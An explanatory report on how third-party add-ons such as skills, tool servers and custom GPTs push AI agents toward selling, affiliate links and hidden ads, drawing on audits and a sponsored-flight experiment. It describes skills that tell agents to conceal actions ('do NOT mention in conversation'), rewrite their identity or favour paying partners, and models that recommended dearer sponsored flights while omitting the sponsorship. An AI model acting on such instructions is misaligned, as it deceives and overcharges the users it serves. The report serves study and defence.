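# Third-party add-ons that turn AI agents toward selling and engagement

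## What add-ons are and how they reach the model

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and takes actions for someone over several steps. It may search the web, compare what it finds, fill in a form and send a message, choosing each step based on the one before. Outsiders can extend many agents with add-ons, which are installable modules that give the agent more instructions, tools or data. For example, an add-on can connect an agent to a calendar or supply a company's rules for formatting reports. It can also direct the agent to recommend certain products, insert links that earn the add-on's author a commission, or keep a person talking. The company whose name is on the agent may never have reviewed the add-on's contents.

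A model's output depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, and on its context, all the text it is given before it produces the next output. The context starts with a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's messages, and grows as the work goes on. A program called a framework assembles this text, passes it to the model and carries out the actions the model requests. Examples include OpenClaw, an open-source framework that people run on their own machines, and Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic. Add-ons work mainly by adding text to the context. Markers show the model roughly where each part came from, but everything arrives as one sequence, and nothing strictly separates the user's instructions from a stranger's.

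Add-ons spread quickly. Skills, add-ons made of text files, first appeared in Claude Code in October 2025. By January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had collected 98,380 of them from two community registries for *Do Not Mention This to the User*. Developer kits for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, passed 400 million monthly downloads in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

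### The routes into the context

A skill is a folder built around a file called SKILL.md, which begins with a name and a short description. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes how skills load. When the agent starts, the framework puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt. The full instructions, in the body of the file, enter the context only if the model judges the skill relevant to the task. The model also reads other documents in the folder only when they are relevant, but the agent can run a script without reading it.

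The description is short, but it appears in every conversation, including those unrelated to the skill, and it largely determines whether the model ever opens the body.

It depends on the framework who can change a skill after installation. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, a skill from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, is a local copy that changes when the user runs an update command. One such command updates every skill in the workspace. By default, OpenClaw also watches the skill folders and picks up an altered file by the agent's next turn. Claude Code distributes skills inside plugins, which are bundles that can also hold tool servers. According to Anthropic's guide to installing plugins, Claude Code automatically updates those from most of the official marketplaces, but updates those from third-party marketplaces automatically only if the user turns that setting on.

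Users can read a skill because it is plain text on their own disk. Anthropic advises them to thoroughly audit any skill from a less-trusted source, and OpenClaw tells them to treat third-party skills as "untrusted code". But users can easily install a skill without reading it. Claude Code's details pane normally lists what a plugin will add, but for a plugin from a custom marketplace it may show only a notice that the components will be discovered at installation. Installing a plugin also installs the plugins it depends on, which may add text from an author the user didn't choose. In OpenClaw, a ClawHub skill is installed by default in the folder with the highest precedence, so it overrides any bundled skill with the same name.

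Tools take another route to the model. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program, often on the author's own machines, that offers tools to agents. The framework requests a list of tools from the server and receives each tool's name, input specification and usually a description. This text goes into the context so that the model can decide which tool to call and when. MCP allows the list to change, so an author can rewrite a description without touching anything on the user's computer. A framework may keep an old copy of the list, but the server sets how long, according to the announcement of the protocol's latest version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also read general instructions that a server supplies for all its tools, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*.

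Users may never see a tool description, because authors write it for the model. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that some programs displayed the text at first but gave no notice when it changed. OpenAI once dealt with this by locking tool names and descriptions after publication, according to guidelines a developer quoted in the forum thread *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*. Under the current, looser procedure, described in OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, OpenAI scans each published server daily, and eligible changes go live once they pass automated checks. If the checks flag a change, the old description stays in use. Authors still have to upload a new package to change a bundled skill.

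Someone can inspect a tool's description in advance, but not its results, because every call brings fresh text from the author's server into the context. Even while OpenAI froze descriptions, "all actual tool calls still make their way to your live server", according to a reply in the forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*. The author can therefore change the results at any time, and could return different results to different people. The Model Context Protocol recommends that frameworks validate results before passing them to the model, but this kind of validation catches malformed data and cannot establish that, for example, a list of hotels is complete. The user usually reads the agent's summary and not the raw result.

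Persona and memory files are the most persistent route to the model. OpenClaw's *System prompt* describes a set of files that OpenClaw inserts into the context on every turn, including SOUL.md, which sets the agent's persona and tone, and MEMORY.md, which summarizes what the agent should remember. According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, Hermes, another framework, places its persona file word for word at the front of the prompt and lets the agent write its own memory, which loads at the next session. These files belong to the user, who can edit them, but an add-on can reach them indirectly. A skill's instructions can ask the agent to save a note, which stays in memory after the user removes the add-on. A skill's scripts run with the user's own privileges, as Liu and colleagues stress. OpenClaw also has internal hooks, small programs that run while it assembles the prompt, and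 a hook can swap one persona file for another.

Memory can also carry text from one channel to another. OpenAI says its personal agents, called Dots, keep the same memory and plugins whether a person writes to them in the ChatGPT app or by text message.

Apps and custom GPTs offer these routes to people who install nothing on their own machines. An app in ChatGPT is an MCP server, sometimes with its own panel in the conversation, so its text reaches the model as tool descriptions and results. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT with instructions, reference files and tools chosen by its maker. The instructions apply from the first message and the maker can edit them later, while users see a name and a short description. OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs on all plans and directs makers to plugins (*Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*). Koumpouras (2026), in *Το ChatGPT τελειώνει ένα από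 τα καλύτερα χαρακτηριστικά*, gave the date as 11 December 2026. Personal accounts can no longer create new GPTs, but makers can still edit existing ones (OpenAI, *Creating and editing GPTs*).

### The six parties

Any of six parties could be responsible for an add-on's effects, and they differ in what they can see and change. One company may be several of these parties. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models, makes Claude Code and runs a marketplace for it.

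| Party | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider: trains the model and offers access to it | The context of each request, if the model runs on its servers; not the deal that pays the author | Training, default behaviour, terms of use |
| Framework maker: writes the software that runs the agent | How the context comes together; few or no conversations if users run the software themselves | Where third-party text goes, which actions need approval, what warnings appear |
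| Registry: lists add-ons for others to find | Submitted files and tool descriptions; not each result a live server returns | Admission, scanning, prominence, removal |
| Author: writes the add-on or runs its server | Its own text and income; the calls that reach its server | The add-on's wording and results, often after installation |
| Deployer: puts an agent before its customers | Settings, sales figures, chats with customers | Which add-ons run, how hard they sell, what customers learn about them |
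| User: relies on the agent | Replies and some requests for approval | Installing and removing add-ons on their own agent; in a shop's chat window, little beyond leaving |

Registries differ most in how they vet and promote the add-ons they list. The two that Liu and colleagues studied mainly index public code repositories and do no central vetting. ClawHub shows the results of security scans on each skill's page. OpenAI reviews submissions, and when it began accepting them, it announced that ChatGPT itself might in future recommend apps that "resonate with users", which would go beyond listing them.

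The Model Context Protocol "intentionally limits server visibility into prompts", according to its *Specification* (2025), so a hotel server receives the city and dates but need not receive the reason for the trip. The add-on's author therefore has a limited view of the user's request, but is the only party sure to know what the add-on earns.

The main protection for users is consent. The same specification requires explicit consent before an agent invokes any tool, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. In ChatGPT, users can choose whether connected apps ask permission always, before making changes, or only before important changes. These controls cover an agent's actions but not how it presents options. An agent that lists the more expensive of two hotels first has not taken an action that needs approval, and no approval request will mention the order of the list.

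### Changing the aim without changing the model

An agent's effective objective is the aim that best explains what it does, even if its maker states a different one. Its character is the set of stable dispositions it shows across tasks, such as candour or pushiness. An add-on can alter either one without changing the model's weights.

An add-on changes a model's output by adding text to its context, without changing its weights. Given weights $\theta$ and context $c$, the model assigns a probability $p_\theta(y \mid c)$ to each possible output $y$. When an add-on contributes text $s$, the probability becomes $p_\theta(y \mid c, s)$, with the same $\theta$. Model providers train their models to follow instructions in the context because this makes them useful, so an instruction to favour partner hotels makes replies that favour those hotels more likely. If the user deletes the instruction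 and starts a new session, the earlier behaviour returns, unless a copy of the instruction was saved to memory.

Text in the context influences a model but does not control it. OpenClaw says its own safety instructions "guide model behavior but do not enforce policy", and the same is true of a seller's instructions. The model's training and anything else in the context can outweigh them, so how often a model follows them has to be measured by experiment.

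An agent's character is just as easy to change. OpenClaw's guide to the persona file suggests lines such as "have a take" and "skip filler", and a few of these are enough to give an agent a recognisable manner in whatever it does. Commercial products offer something similar as a setting. Rep AI sells shopping assistants to online stores, and its *What are Sales Skills?* describes an "eagerness" level that controls how readily the assistant approaches a hesitating shopper. The default is high on several of its plans. A high level makes the assistant pushier, whether the setting works through instructions to a model or through ordinary code.

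An agent's objective and its character can vary independently. An agent might steer bookings to a hotel that pays for them while keeping a mild tone, and another might nag its user about exercise because the user asked it to. A separate question is whether an instruction to sell one thing makes a model pushier or less candid in unrelated tasks.

### Three cases to keep apart

"Sales skill" is an ambiguous phrase, and much confusion comes from treating everything under that name alike.

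Case A is an add-on that helps its user write marketing aimed at other people. *Custom skills*, a help page from the marketing-software company Customer.io, lists typical uses such as writing messages in the brand's voice and reviewing a campaign before launch. The agent is doing what its user wants. If the resulting email misleads anyone, it misleads the recipients, and the user who sent it is responsible, as they would be for any other email.

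Case B is a sales add-on that a merchant installs in its own customer-facing assistant. Rep AI offers skills to "convert hesitant shoppers before they leave your site", where "convert" means getting shoppers to take the step the seller wants. One skill nudges shoppers who leave a full cart, and another suggests more products as soon as they add something to it. Klaviyo, a marketing platform, publishes a prompt that merchants can paste into its shopping assistant to create their own skill. Klaviyo's *Customer Agent for Sales* lists "low-stock urgency" among the ways to raise conversion, along with bundles and cart recovery. A warning that only two coats remain is useful if it is true, but Klaviyo's prompt doesn't require stock to actually be low. If the number is invented, the warning is a dark pattern, a design that pushes people into choices they would not otherwise make. The shopper did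 not install the add-on and cannot remove it, but can at least see whose shop it is.

Case C is an add-on that makes a user's own assistant try to make money for the add-on's author. The user has every reason to think the assistant works for them, and may have installed the add-on for a legitimate function that it also performs.

The same instruction to stress scarcity and close with a call to buy produces an advertisement in a copywriter's drafting tool, a sales pitch in a shop's chat window, and something closer to a betrayal in a personal assistant. Scanning the file alone will not show which of these it will produce.

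### A hotel booking, worked through

In an invented example of case C, a traveller asks her assistant for a quiet double room in Ghent on Friday night. Two rooms would suit her equally well. One costs 90 euros and earns the add-on's author nothing, while the other costs 140 euros and earns the author a 12 per cent commission.

If she books the more expensive room, she spends 50 euros more than she had to, and the author earns 0.12 × 140 = 16.80 euros. The more expensive hotel keeps the remaining 123.20 euros, and the cheaper one loses a 90-euro sale. The model provider, the framework maker and the registry earn nothing from the booking in this example, although the recommendation appears under the assistant's name.

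If the author instead earns 12 per cent on both rooms, the cheaper one pays the author 10.80 euros. Moving her to the more expensive one then earns the author only 6 euros more, and still costs her an extra 50.

The add-on could produce this result by any of the routes:

- **Skill description.** A line such as "use for every question about travel" puts the skill forward whenever she mentions a trip. No money moves yet; the line only gets the body opened.
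- **Skill body.** An instruction to list partner hotels first, and to leave the commission unmentioned, works even if the agent has found both prices. She could discover it by reading the file.
- **Script.** A script can build the booking address and attach an affiliate link, which carries an identifier that earns its owner a commission. The model need never read the script, so it cannot disclose what the script does. The link alone costs her nothing if the ranking is honest.
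- **Tool description.** The claim that the tool covers every hotel in the city discourages the agent from searching elsewhere, and the 90-euro room never comes up.
- **Tool result.** The server simply omits the 90-euro room. The agent then recommends the best value it can see, which is the room at 140.
- **Memory.** A saved note that she prefers the partner's hotels can cost her another 50 euros on the next trip. If she has removed the add-on by then, and its link with it, the author no longer earns the commission, but she still overpays.
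- **Custom GPT.** If she had gone to a hotel-finding GPT, its maker's instructions would have applied from her first message, and the maker could have added the preference for partners long after she began to trust it.

The example becomes case B if the same instruction is given to the assistant in the hotel's own chat window, since nobody would expect that assistant to mention a cheaper room down the street. It becomes case A if the hotel's marketing manager uses a skill to write an email praising the 140-euro room.

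The numbers also give a rough measure of how far the effective objective has moved. Suppose the agent chooses as though it were maximising

$$\text{value to the user} - \text{price} + \lambda \times \text{commission},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight it gives to the author's income. With $\lambda = 0$ it picks the 90-euro room. The two rooms are worth the same to her, so it picks the dearer one only if $16.80\,\lambda > 50$, which means $\lambda$ above about 3. An agent that had both rooms in its context and still recommended the dearer one was acting as if a euro for the author outweighed nearly three of hers. If both rooms paid commission, the weight would have to exceed 8.

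The calculation fails for the server that hid the cheaper room, because the model recommends the 140-euro room with $\lambda = 0$. It is still looking for good value among the options it has. The agent as a whole, model and tools together, now serves the author's income, although the model's aim has not changed. The user pays the same in both situations and may read the same reply. Telling them apart requires a record of what was in the context, and the Model Context Protocol only recommends that frameworks log tool use.

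## What surveys of published add-ons have found

Most surveys of published add-ons have looked for malware. In the main exception, *Ads for Agents* (November 2026), Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues searched public MCP servers for advertising and tried to work out who had put it there.

### A census of advertising in MCP servers

No single list covers every MCP server, so Pouryousef and colleagues built their own from the traces that server authors and users leave. They identified 173 ad networks that target agents, which a server's author may join, and searched the two main public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages, where an author may publish the server's code. They also searched 41 server directories, logs of the security certificates issued for web addresses, and settings files that users had posted on GitHub, which contain the addresses of servers they use. This gave them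 332,130 remote addresses, or endpoints, and 122,656 packages whose code they could read.

On 12 November the researchers contacted every endpoint, and 101,363 answered without a login and listed what they offered. The researchers then called only the tools that seemed safe, which meant read-only tools that accepted made-up inputs and did not touch private data or bill an advertiser. A language model wrote a suitable query for each tool, and 79,892 servers returned at least one usable result. The researchers read the packages without running them.

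An item counted as an ad only if there was evidence that someone had paid or would pay for it, such as a "sponsored" mark, a recognisable affiliate link or the author's statement about commissions. Automated searches flagged possible cases, and language models applied the definition to the strongest candidates and to samples of the rest.

The coders confirmed signs of advertising on 579 endpoints (0.57% of those that answered) and in 52 packages (0.04%). On 495 of the endpoints, the signs were in the text that servers supply about themselves, such as tool descriptions. When queried, 226 endpoints returned ads, including 142 of those 495. The other 84 had no confirmed advertising in their descriptions, so a user who read those descriptions before connecting might not have learned about the ads.

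**Who inserts the ads.** On about half of the 226 servers, the server's author had inserted the ads. Nearly all of the ad-serving packages also carried the author's own affiliate identifier. The researchers could not tell who had inserted about two fifths of the ads. Ad networks may be responsible for more than the count suggests, since an author's own insertions are the easiest to prove. Still, only ten servers mentioned any of the 173 networks in their descriptions, and most of the networks place ads in chat apps and agent programs, not through tools. Because so many authors act separately, a labelling rule for ad networks would miss most of the ads, and Pouryousef and colleagues propose putting a label into the protocol itself.

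Most of the server authors' ads were affiliate links, which appeared on 97 servers, while sponsored placements appeared on nine. A server may attach its identifier to links it would have returned anyway, which alone costs the user nothing, as in the hotel example. A sponsored item, however, can change which results the agent receives and in what order. An author who earns commissions also has a motive to reorder the results, but the census did not test whether any did. The 579 is therefore not a count of servers that steer people towards worse products.

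**How ads follow the query.** The researchers gave 171 tools two topics each. They asked about each topic plainly and then, for most tools, with an intention to buy, as in "buy running shoes online". (The other tools got a narrower question.) They repeated everything in five rounds, 15 minutes apart, and compared the sets of ads $A$ and $B$ in two responses by their Jaccard similarity,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

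the number of ads in both sets divided by the number in either. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Repeating a query gave an average of 0.94. Changing the topic lowered this by 0.42, and changing only the intent lowered it by 0.40. Two lists of ten ads that share seven have a similarity of $7/13$, or 0.54, which is about what remained after a change of intent.

However, few tools were close to the average. The ads from 45% of the tools stayed the same whatever the topic, while 29% of the tools replaced almost all of their ads when it changed. Users who signal that they intend to buy do get different paid links, but this doesn't necessarily mean that a server is targeting them. If a server adds its affiliate identifier to every search result, its "ads" will change whenever the results do.

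**What the agent learns about them.** The researchers checked 6,499 ads for five pieces of information that American and European advertising rules call for.

| What came with the ad | Share of ads |
|---|---|
| The advertiser's name | 30.0% |
| A statement of the commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| An explicit sponsored label | 9.3% |
| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| The reason for showing this ad | 5.5% |
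| None of the five | 42.2% |

No ad had all five. Ads in dedicated data fields had three of the five on average, while ads marked in running text had about one. In 100 tools that answered both general and commercial queries, queries that showed an intention to buy changed the ads but not their labelling.

The destination was also hidden in 64.9% of the links, usually because the link went first to the add-on author's own server and otherwise because it went through an affiliate network. An agent would have to open such a link to find out which shop it led to. The researchers opened none, since a click can register a commission. Ad-blocking lists don't help much. EasyList, which many browser ad blockers use, matched 4.5% of the links, and blocking an author's server would also block everything else it offers.

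### Why the counts are lower bounds

Pouryousef and colleagues describe their measurements as a lower bound on advertising in MCP. Nearly 160,000 of the endpoints required credentials, and only their users can see any ads there. The two largest directories, with about 41,000 entries between them, blocked crawlers, so servers listed only there are missing from the data.

The safety rules also excluded many of the tools where commissions seem most likely. About a third of all tools were not read-only, and these would include tools that place orders or make bookings. The remaining tools received fixed queries from one location on a few dates, so a server that shows ads only on other topics or in other countries appeared to have no ads. The team confirmed that 226 servers return ads. Its statistical estimate for the group it sampled from is about 496, which allows for candidates it had only sampled.

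The definition leaves out the cases that are hardest to detect. A server that drops the 90-euro room from its results under a private agreement would count as free of ads, because it shows no label, affiliate link or statement about commissions.

For these reasons, 579 is a minimum for the number of servers with ads. The share could still be lower than 0.57%, because many servers behind a login may be internal company tools with no advertising. The census did not cover skills.

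### What malware audits count

Researchers have studied the security of skills more than the advertising in them. Liu and colleagues searched the collection of 98,380 skills from January 2026 for deliberate abuse. They first checked every skill against 14 patterns of attack, using text searches for the code and a language model for the instructions, which left 4,287 suspects. They then ran each suspect in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords and recorded what it did. Two researchers reviewed by hand the 762 that set off an alarm and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. A single publisher had produced 85 of them, mostly skills that posed as connections to well-known brands.

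This is also a lower bound. Each run lasted at most a minute, and when the researchers examined a sample of unconfirmed suspects, 93.2% contained triggers that had stayed dormant.

Some of the 157 skills were designed to change the agent's behavior as well as affect the user's computer. The second most common technique was "behavior manipulation", wording that alters the agent's decisions, often so that it won't warn its user. One email skill contained instructions to send a blind copy of messages to an outside address, adding "do NOT mention in conversation". Liu and colleagues describe no examples in which an agent is told to secretly act against its user in order to sell something.

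Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, used public reports of attacks to find 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, including some the registry had already removed. Of these, 86.3% named a fake program as a prerequisite. Two accounts had published 569 of the 703. Only 12 mainly targeted the agent's goal, role or instructions. Of those 12, five redirected the agent's task, three overrode its instructions, two replaced its identity, one told it to ignore safety rules and one put biased or false content into its answers.

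The two add-ons that rewrote the agent's identity did so with little effort. They cast the agent as an "Autonomous Digital Sovereign Agent", and a helper script found the sentence in the agent's prompt beginning "Your purpose is" and replaced it with one the author had written. The script also added instructions to collect other agents' prompts and spread the project to them. This aim was strange and had little to do with shopping, but the author could have used the same line of code to insert a sales target.

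Twelve out of 703 is a share of known malware, so it is weak evidence of how many published skills redirect an agent. Guo and colleagues started with reports from security researchers, who mostly look for skills that steal passwords and cryptocurrency. Those reports would rarely have included a skill that quietly favoured one brand of luggage.

A smaller audit, *ClawdPwned*, compared 2,556 OpenClaw skills with a standard list of security risks for language-model applications and judged 49 to be probably malicious. One of them, "buy-anything", collected full credit card details and made purchases on its own. The audit flagged it for collecting the card details and spending without authorisation, but did not consider advice about what to buy.

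### An openly described sales skill

A hypothetical skill accurately described as "recommends our partner hotels and encourages the user to book today" would pass all of these audits. Liu and colleagues counted a skill as malicious if it deliberately stole credentials, sent out private data, ran outside code, exceeded its privileges, bypassed safety controls or had functions that its description did not reveal. The hotel skill would do none of these things.

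The survey would probably have missed even a hidden preference for partner hotels, although the definition covers hidden functions. A skill reached the final review only if it triggered an alarm by leaking a fake password, making an unexpected connection, unpacking disguised code or seeking higher privileges. A skill can make an agent recommend the 140-euro room instead of the 90-euro one without doing any of these things.

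*MalSkillBench* has two categories that come closer to this behavior. One covers skills that covertly redirect the agent's task, and the other covers skills that put biased or false content into its answers. Because few real examples existed, Guo and colleagues had a language model write more, then tested detection tools on the whole set. Two of the stronger detectors caught only 35.8% and 32.1% of the skills in the biased or false content category. The researchers attribute this to a similarity with harmless skills, which also assign the agent a role, tell it how to reply and set it an objective. A detector has to judge whether those instructions serve the task the skill advertises, and they do if that task is selling.

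Another difficulty is that Guo and colleagues used the 4,000 most downloaded skills on ClawHub as the benchmark's harmless examples, reasoning that these had passed the registry's screening and were widely used. Any sales skill among them was therefore assumed to be harmless, and a detector that flagged it would have lost points for a false alarm.

*Inside the Skill Market* (2026) reports the same thing on the registry itself, where the checks cover matters such as credentials, installation and the scope of instructions. Both of ClawHub's scanners rated *Marketing Skills*, published by Jordan Chops, as "Benign". The add-on has 23 modules on topics such as advertising and copywriting, and the scan found only guidance files and no requests for credentials or software. That rating is reasonable for a marketer's reference library, but it does not address how such guidance affects an agent that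 is advising a customer.

There is a good case for leaving openly described sales skills out of a malware count, because selling is legal and the person who installs the skill can read what it does. But that person may be a merchant rather than the shopper who hears the pitch.

### The money-radar skill

One documented skill, money-radar, turned a personal assistant into a source of commissions, which makes it an example of case C. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found it on ClawHub while studying the registry between February and May 2026.

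1. It presented itself as an adviser on overseas financial products. It offered to compare brokerages, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore.
2. Whenever the agent used the skill, its instructions required the agent to begin by downloading a file from a website outside ClawHub.
3. The file listed about 60 products in eight categories, each with a referral link that identified who had sent the customer.
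4. The skill told the agent always to use the links provided.
5. The agent then answered the user's question from this list, so the links arrived as part of what looked like expert advice.

The skill combined two of the routes described earlier. Its instructions were fixed, but they sent the agent to a live source that its author could change at any time. Anyone who inspected the skill on the day it was published could therefore have read only that day's list.

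Unit 42 distinguishes this from older affiliate fraud, in which software intercepts a link that someone was already about to click. Here the skill produced both the recommendation and the link.

The skill's instructions did disclose that the links included referrer tracking, according to Unit 42's translation from the Chinese. Users could have read this in the file, but someone who only asked which brokerage to choose had no reason to open it. If the public description had also mentioned referral fees, the skill would have been much closer to an openly described sales skill, even with the same instructions and list.

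Unit 42 classed money-radar as malicious, partly because the website had already appeared in campaigns that tricked people into pasting harmful commands. The skill had passed the detection tools in use at the time. After Unit 42 reported it, OpenClaw banned the account and deleted the skill. The report gives no figures for installations or commissions and does not compare the listed products with those left out. It therefore shows a working method and a motive, but not that any user suffered a loss.

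A second skill in the same report, letssendit, made money from users more directly. It had agents pool cryptocurrency in the skill author's digital wallet before a new token launched. The author could then buy the token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents, and sell once outside buyers mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

### What registries list under sales and marketing

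Registries openly list many skills for selling, but it is hard to say how many. Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in *Agent Skills*, collected 40,285 skills from the registry skills.sh in February 2026 and had a language model sort them into 20 classes by name and description. Of these, 54.7% were for software engineering. There was no class for sales or marketing, so a copywriting skill would probably have gone under text generation, which held 5.5% of the total.

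Claude Marketplaces, an independent directory, has a *Sales & Marketing skills* category with 1,515 entries, but the last page includes skills for databases, computer graphics and tracking pathogen variants. The directory also files *Marketing Psychology* under productivity and planning, even though that skill offers more than 70 "mental models" for uses such as pricing and persuasive copy.

The popular entries are mostly case A, in which the user is the marketer. In one widely used bundle, the copywriting skill has about 250,000 installs and the marketing psychology skill about 175,000, according to Claude Marketplaces. The descriptions begin with phrases such as "When the user wants to write, rewrite, or improve marketing copy". Other skills in the bundle, listed on skills.sh as *coreyhaines31/marketingskills*, deal with cold emails, pop-ups, paywall upgrades and keeping subscribers from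 leaving. Dark patterns are common in pop-ups and paywalls, but any victims here would be the user's customers.

These descriptions also limit accidental harm. If a traveller with the copywriting skill installed asks for a quiet hotel, the model has no reason to open the skill, because the traveller hasn't asked for marketing copy. But that protection depends on a line or two of text. An author could change the description to "use when the user is deciding what to buy", which could bring the same techniques into the traveller's conversation.

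None of the surveys above sorts sales skills by whose interests they serve, so the view that case A predominates is based on the skills' names and descriptions. Searching a sales category is also a poor way to find case C, because an author who wants commissions from someone else's assistant has a strong incentive to list the skill under the service it appears to provide. Money-radar, for example, was listed under financial advice.

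### Custom GPTs in 2024

Surveys of custom GPTs had already found some of these problems. For *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues searched OpenAI's GPT Store for 10,000 common English words every two weeks from March to October 2024 and collected 755,297 custom GPTs. They found 2,051 that broke OpenAI's rules, in ten categories that included fraud, malware and pornography. After they reported 1,804 of these, OpenAI removed 1,316 within two weeks.

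Their categories came from OpenAI's policies at the time, and none covered advertising or affiliate selling. "Economic harm" included gambling and payday loans, and "fraud" included spam and fake reviews. A GPT that steered travellers towards hotels that paid its maker would not have fitted any category unless it also did something else that was covered. The researchers did find one GPT, built to disguise machine-written text, that called an outside service to fetch an advertisement for the conversation. They described this as a typical way for GPTs to make money, but didn't count how many GPTs did it.

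They also found makers who used GPTs to advertise. One maker published 21 GPTs under different names, aimed at people interested in topics such as artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency. The descriptions promised bonuses and high profits, and all 21 pointed to a website that redirected visitors to a suspected phishing page.

*GPTs Window Shopping* (Zhao, Ikram and Kâafar, 2024) looked at ordinary commercial motives in a collection of about 334,000 GPTs. Many of the makers who promoted their GPTs on an outside store wanted to bring visitors to their blogs and paid services. Pouryousef and colleagues report from the same study that terms related to making money appeared on 48.7% of the 396 reachable makers' websites. These findings suggest that commercial interests were common among makers long before skills appeared, though a website that earns money does not prove that the GPT's instructions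 favour it.

### From listings to influence

A census treats every listing alike, but users don't come across add-ons equally often. If server $i$ receives a share $u_i$ of all the calls that agents make, and a fraction $a_i$ of its results contain ads, the share of calls that return an ad is

$$\sum_i u_i\, a_i .$$

*Ads for Agents* provides some evidence about advertising on each server ($a_i$) but none about how much each server is used ($u_i$). Two hypothetical shares of calls show why usage matters. If the 0.57% of servers with signs of advertising received 0.57% of calls, at most one call in 175 would return an ad. If agents used those servers for most shopping questions and they received 10% of calls, up to one in ten would.

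Install counts help a little in estimating how many people an add-on reaches, and they vary widely among skills. Web search skills made up only 1.4% of the listings that Ling and colleagues collected but averaged 1,268 installs, while the largest class, infrastructure, averaged 114. A biased search skill could therefore affect many more people than its share of the listings suggests. Duplicates also distort the number of listings, since 46.3% shared a name with at least one other.

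*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) audited 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. It excluded skills that nobody used, because they expose nobody to risk, and the most popular skills, on the grounds that others were already examining them. This is a sensible way to find neglected risks, but the results can't be generalized to the skills a typical user encounters.

An installed add-on can influence the user only if the model opens the skill or calls the tool, and the effect then depends on what the model does with the text it receives. It may ignore an ad, pass it on with its label, or present it as its own advice. Pouryousef and colleagues did not study what happens after the server responds. They suggest that a later study replay their recorded responses through agent programs to see how often the agents keep the labels. If an ad comes without a disclosure, even a model that repeats everything it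 received cannot tell the user who is paying.

The last step is the user's decision, which a census of add-ons does not record. A traveller who books the partner's hotel might have chosen it anyway. An add-on's effect is the difference between how often people choose an option with the add-on and how often they would choose it without. Measuring that requires an experiment that gives the same agent the same request with and without the add-on.

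## What an instruction to sell does to a model's advice

Providers train models to treat the system prompt as authoritative, so models are likely to follow a sales instruction placed there. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) tested how likely 23 models were to follow one.

Wu and colleagues first worked out what a sponsor might get a model to do. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as cooperative, with four rules, or maxims: say only what you have grounds to believe (quality), give as much information as the listener needs (quantity), keep to what matters (relevance), and be clear (manner). People generally assume that an assistant follows these rules. The researchers looked for ways advertising could lead an assistant to break each one and arrived at seven scenarios.

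| What the model does for the sponsor | Maxims at stake |
|---|---|
| Recommends a dearer sponsored product over an equal, cheaper one | Relevance |
| Brings up a sponsored product when the user has already chosen another | Relevance |
| Promotes the sponsored product with lies or flowery language | Quality, manner |
| Leaves out that a recommendation is sponsored | Quantity, manner |
| Hides a flaw in the sponsored product | Quantity, manner |
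| Sends the user to a paid service for a task it could do itself | Manner |
| Recommends a sponsored service that is likely to harm the user | Relevance |

### The flight-booking test

In the main experiment, each model played a travel assistant on a flight-booking website. The system prompt named three sponsoring airlines, drawn at random for each trial, and instructed the model to favour them. One version read "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines". Another instructed the model to guide customers towards the sponsors, and a third cited company guidelines that favoured them. The wording made no significant difference to the results.

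A customer then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai. The researchers gave the model two flights with broadly similar schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and another at $500 to $699, and it had to suggest one. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of customer and whether the model reasoned through the problem before answering.

The researchers kept the instruction soft so that a model could suggest the cheaper flight without disobeying it. They report no trials without the instruction, which would have shown its exact effect. But the airlines were random and the flights otherwise alike, so the instruction seems the most likely reason a model would pick a ticket that cost about twice as much.

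Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The table shows the averages for five of the newer models and results from two other tests described below.

| Model (results published April 2026) | Recommended the dearer flight | Left out the sponsorship when raising a sponsored flight | Recommended a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | over 60% |
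| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% | up to 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

The averages combine very different results from the same model. Claude 4.5 Opus averaged 28%, but it almost never recommended the sponsored flight when it reasoned first, so it must have recommended that flight in more than half of the trials without reasoning.

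The models recommended the sponsored flight to richer customers 64.1% of the time and to poorer ones 48.6% of the time. The gap was much wider for Gemini 3 Pro (57 points) and DeepSeek-R1 (62 points). Reasoning widened the gap, mainly by raising the rate for richer customers by 17.5 points. The 9-point fall for poorer customers was within the margin of error.

The profiles differed in more than income. The neurosurgeons and lawyers were flying to a concert, a retreat or a holiday, while the warehouse and fast-food workers were dealing with a family or housing emergency. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the reason for the trip rather than what the customer could afford.

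### What the models left out

In a second test, the customer had already chosen the cheaper, unsponsored flight and asked the assistant to book it. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative in at least some trials. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1 did so in about 94% of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time.

The models favoured the sponsor through emphasis and omission, but the researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more positively than the chosen one in about 95% of the replies that mentioned both, although the sponsors were random and their tickets cost far more. Across all models, 21% of the replies that brought up a sponsored flight left out its price, and 65% did not disclose the sponsorship.

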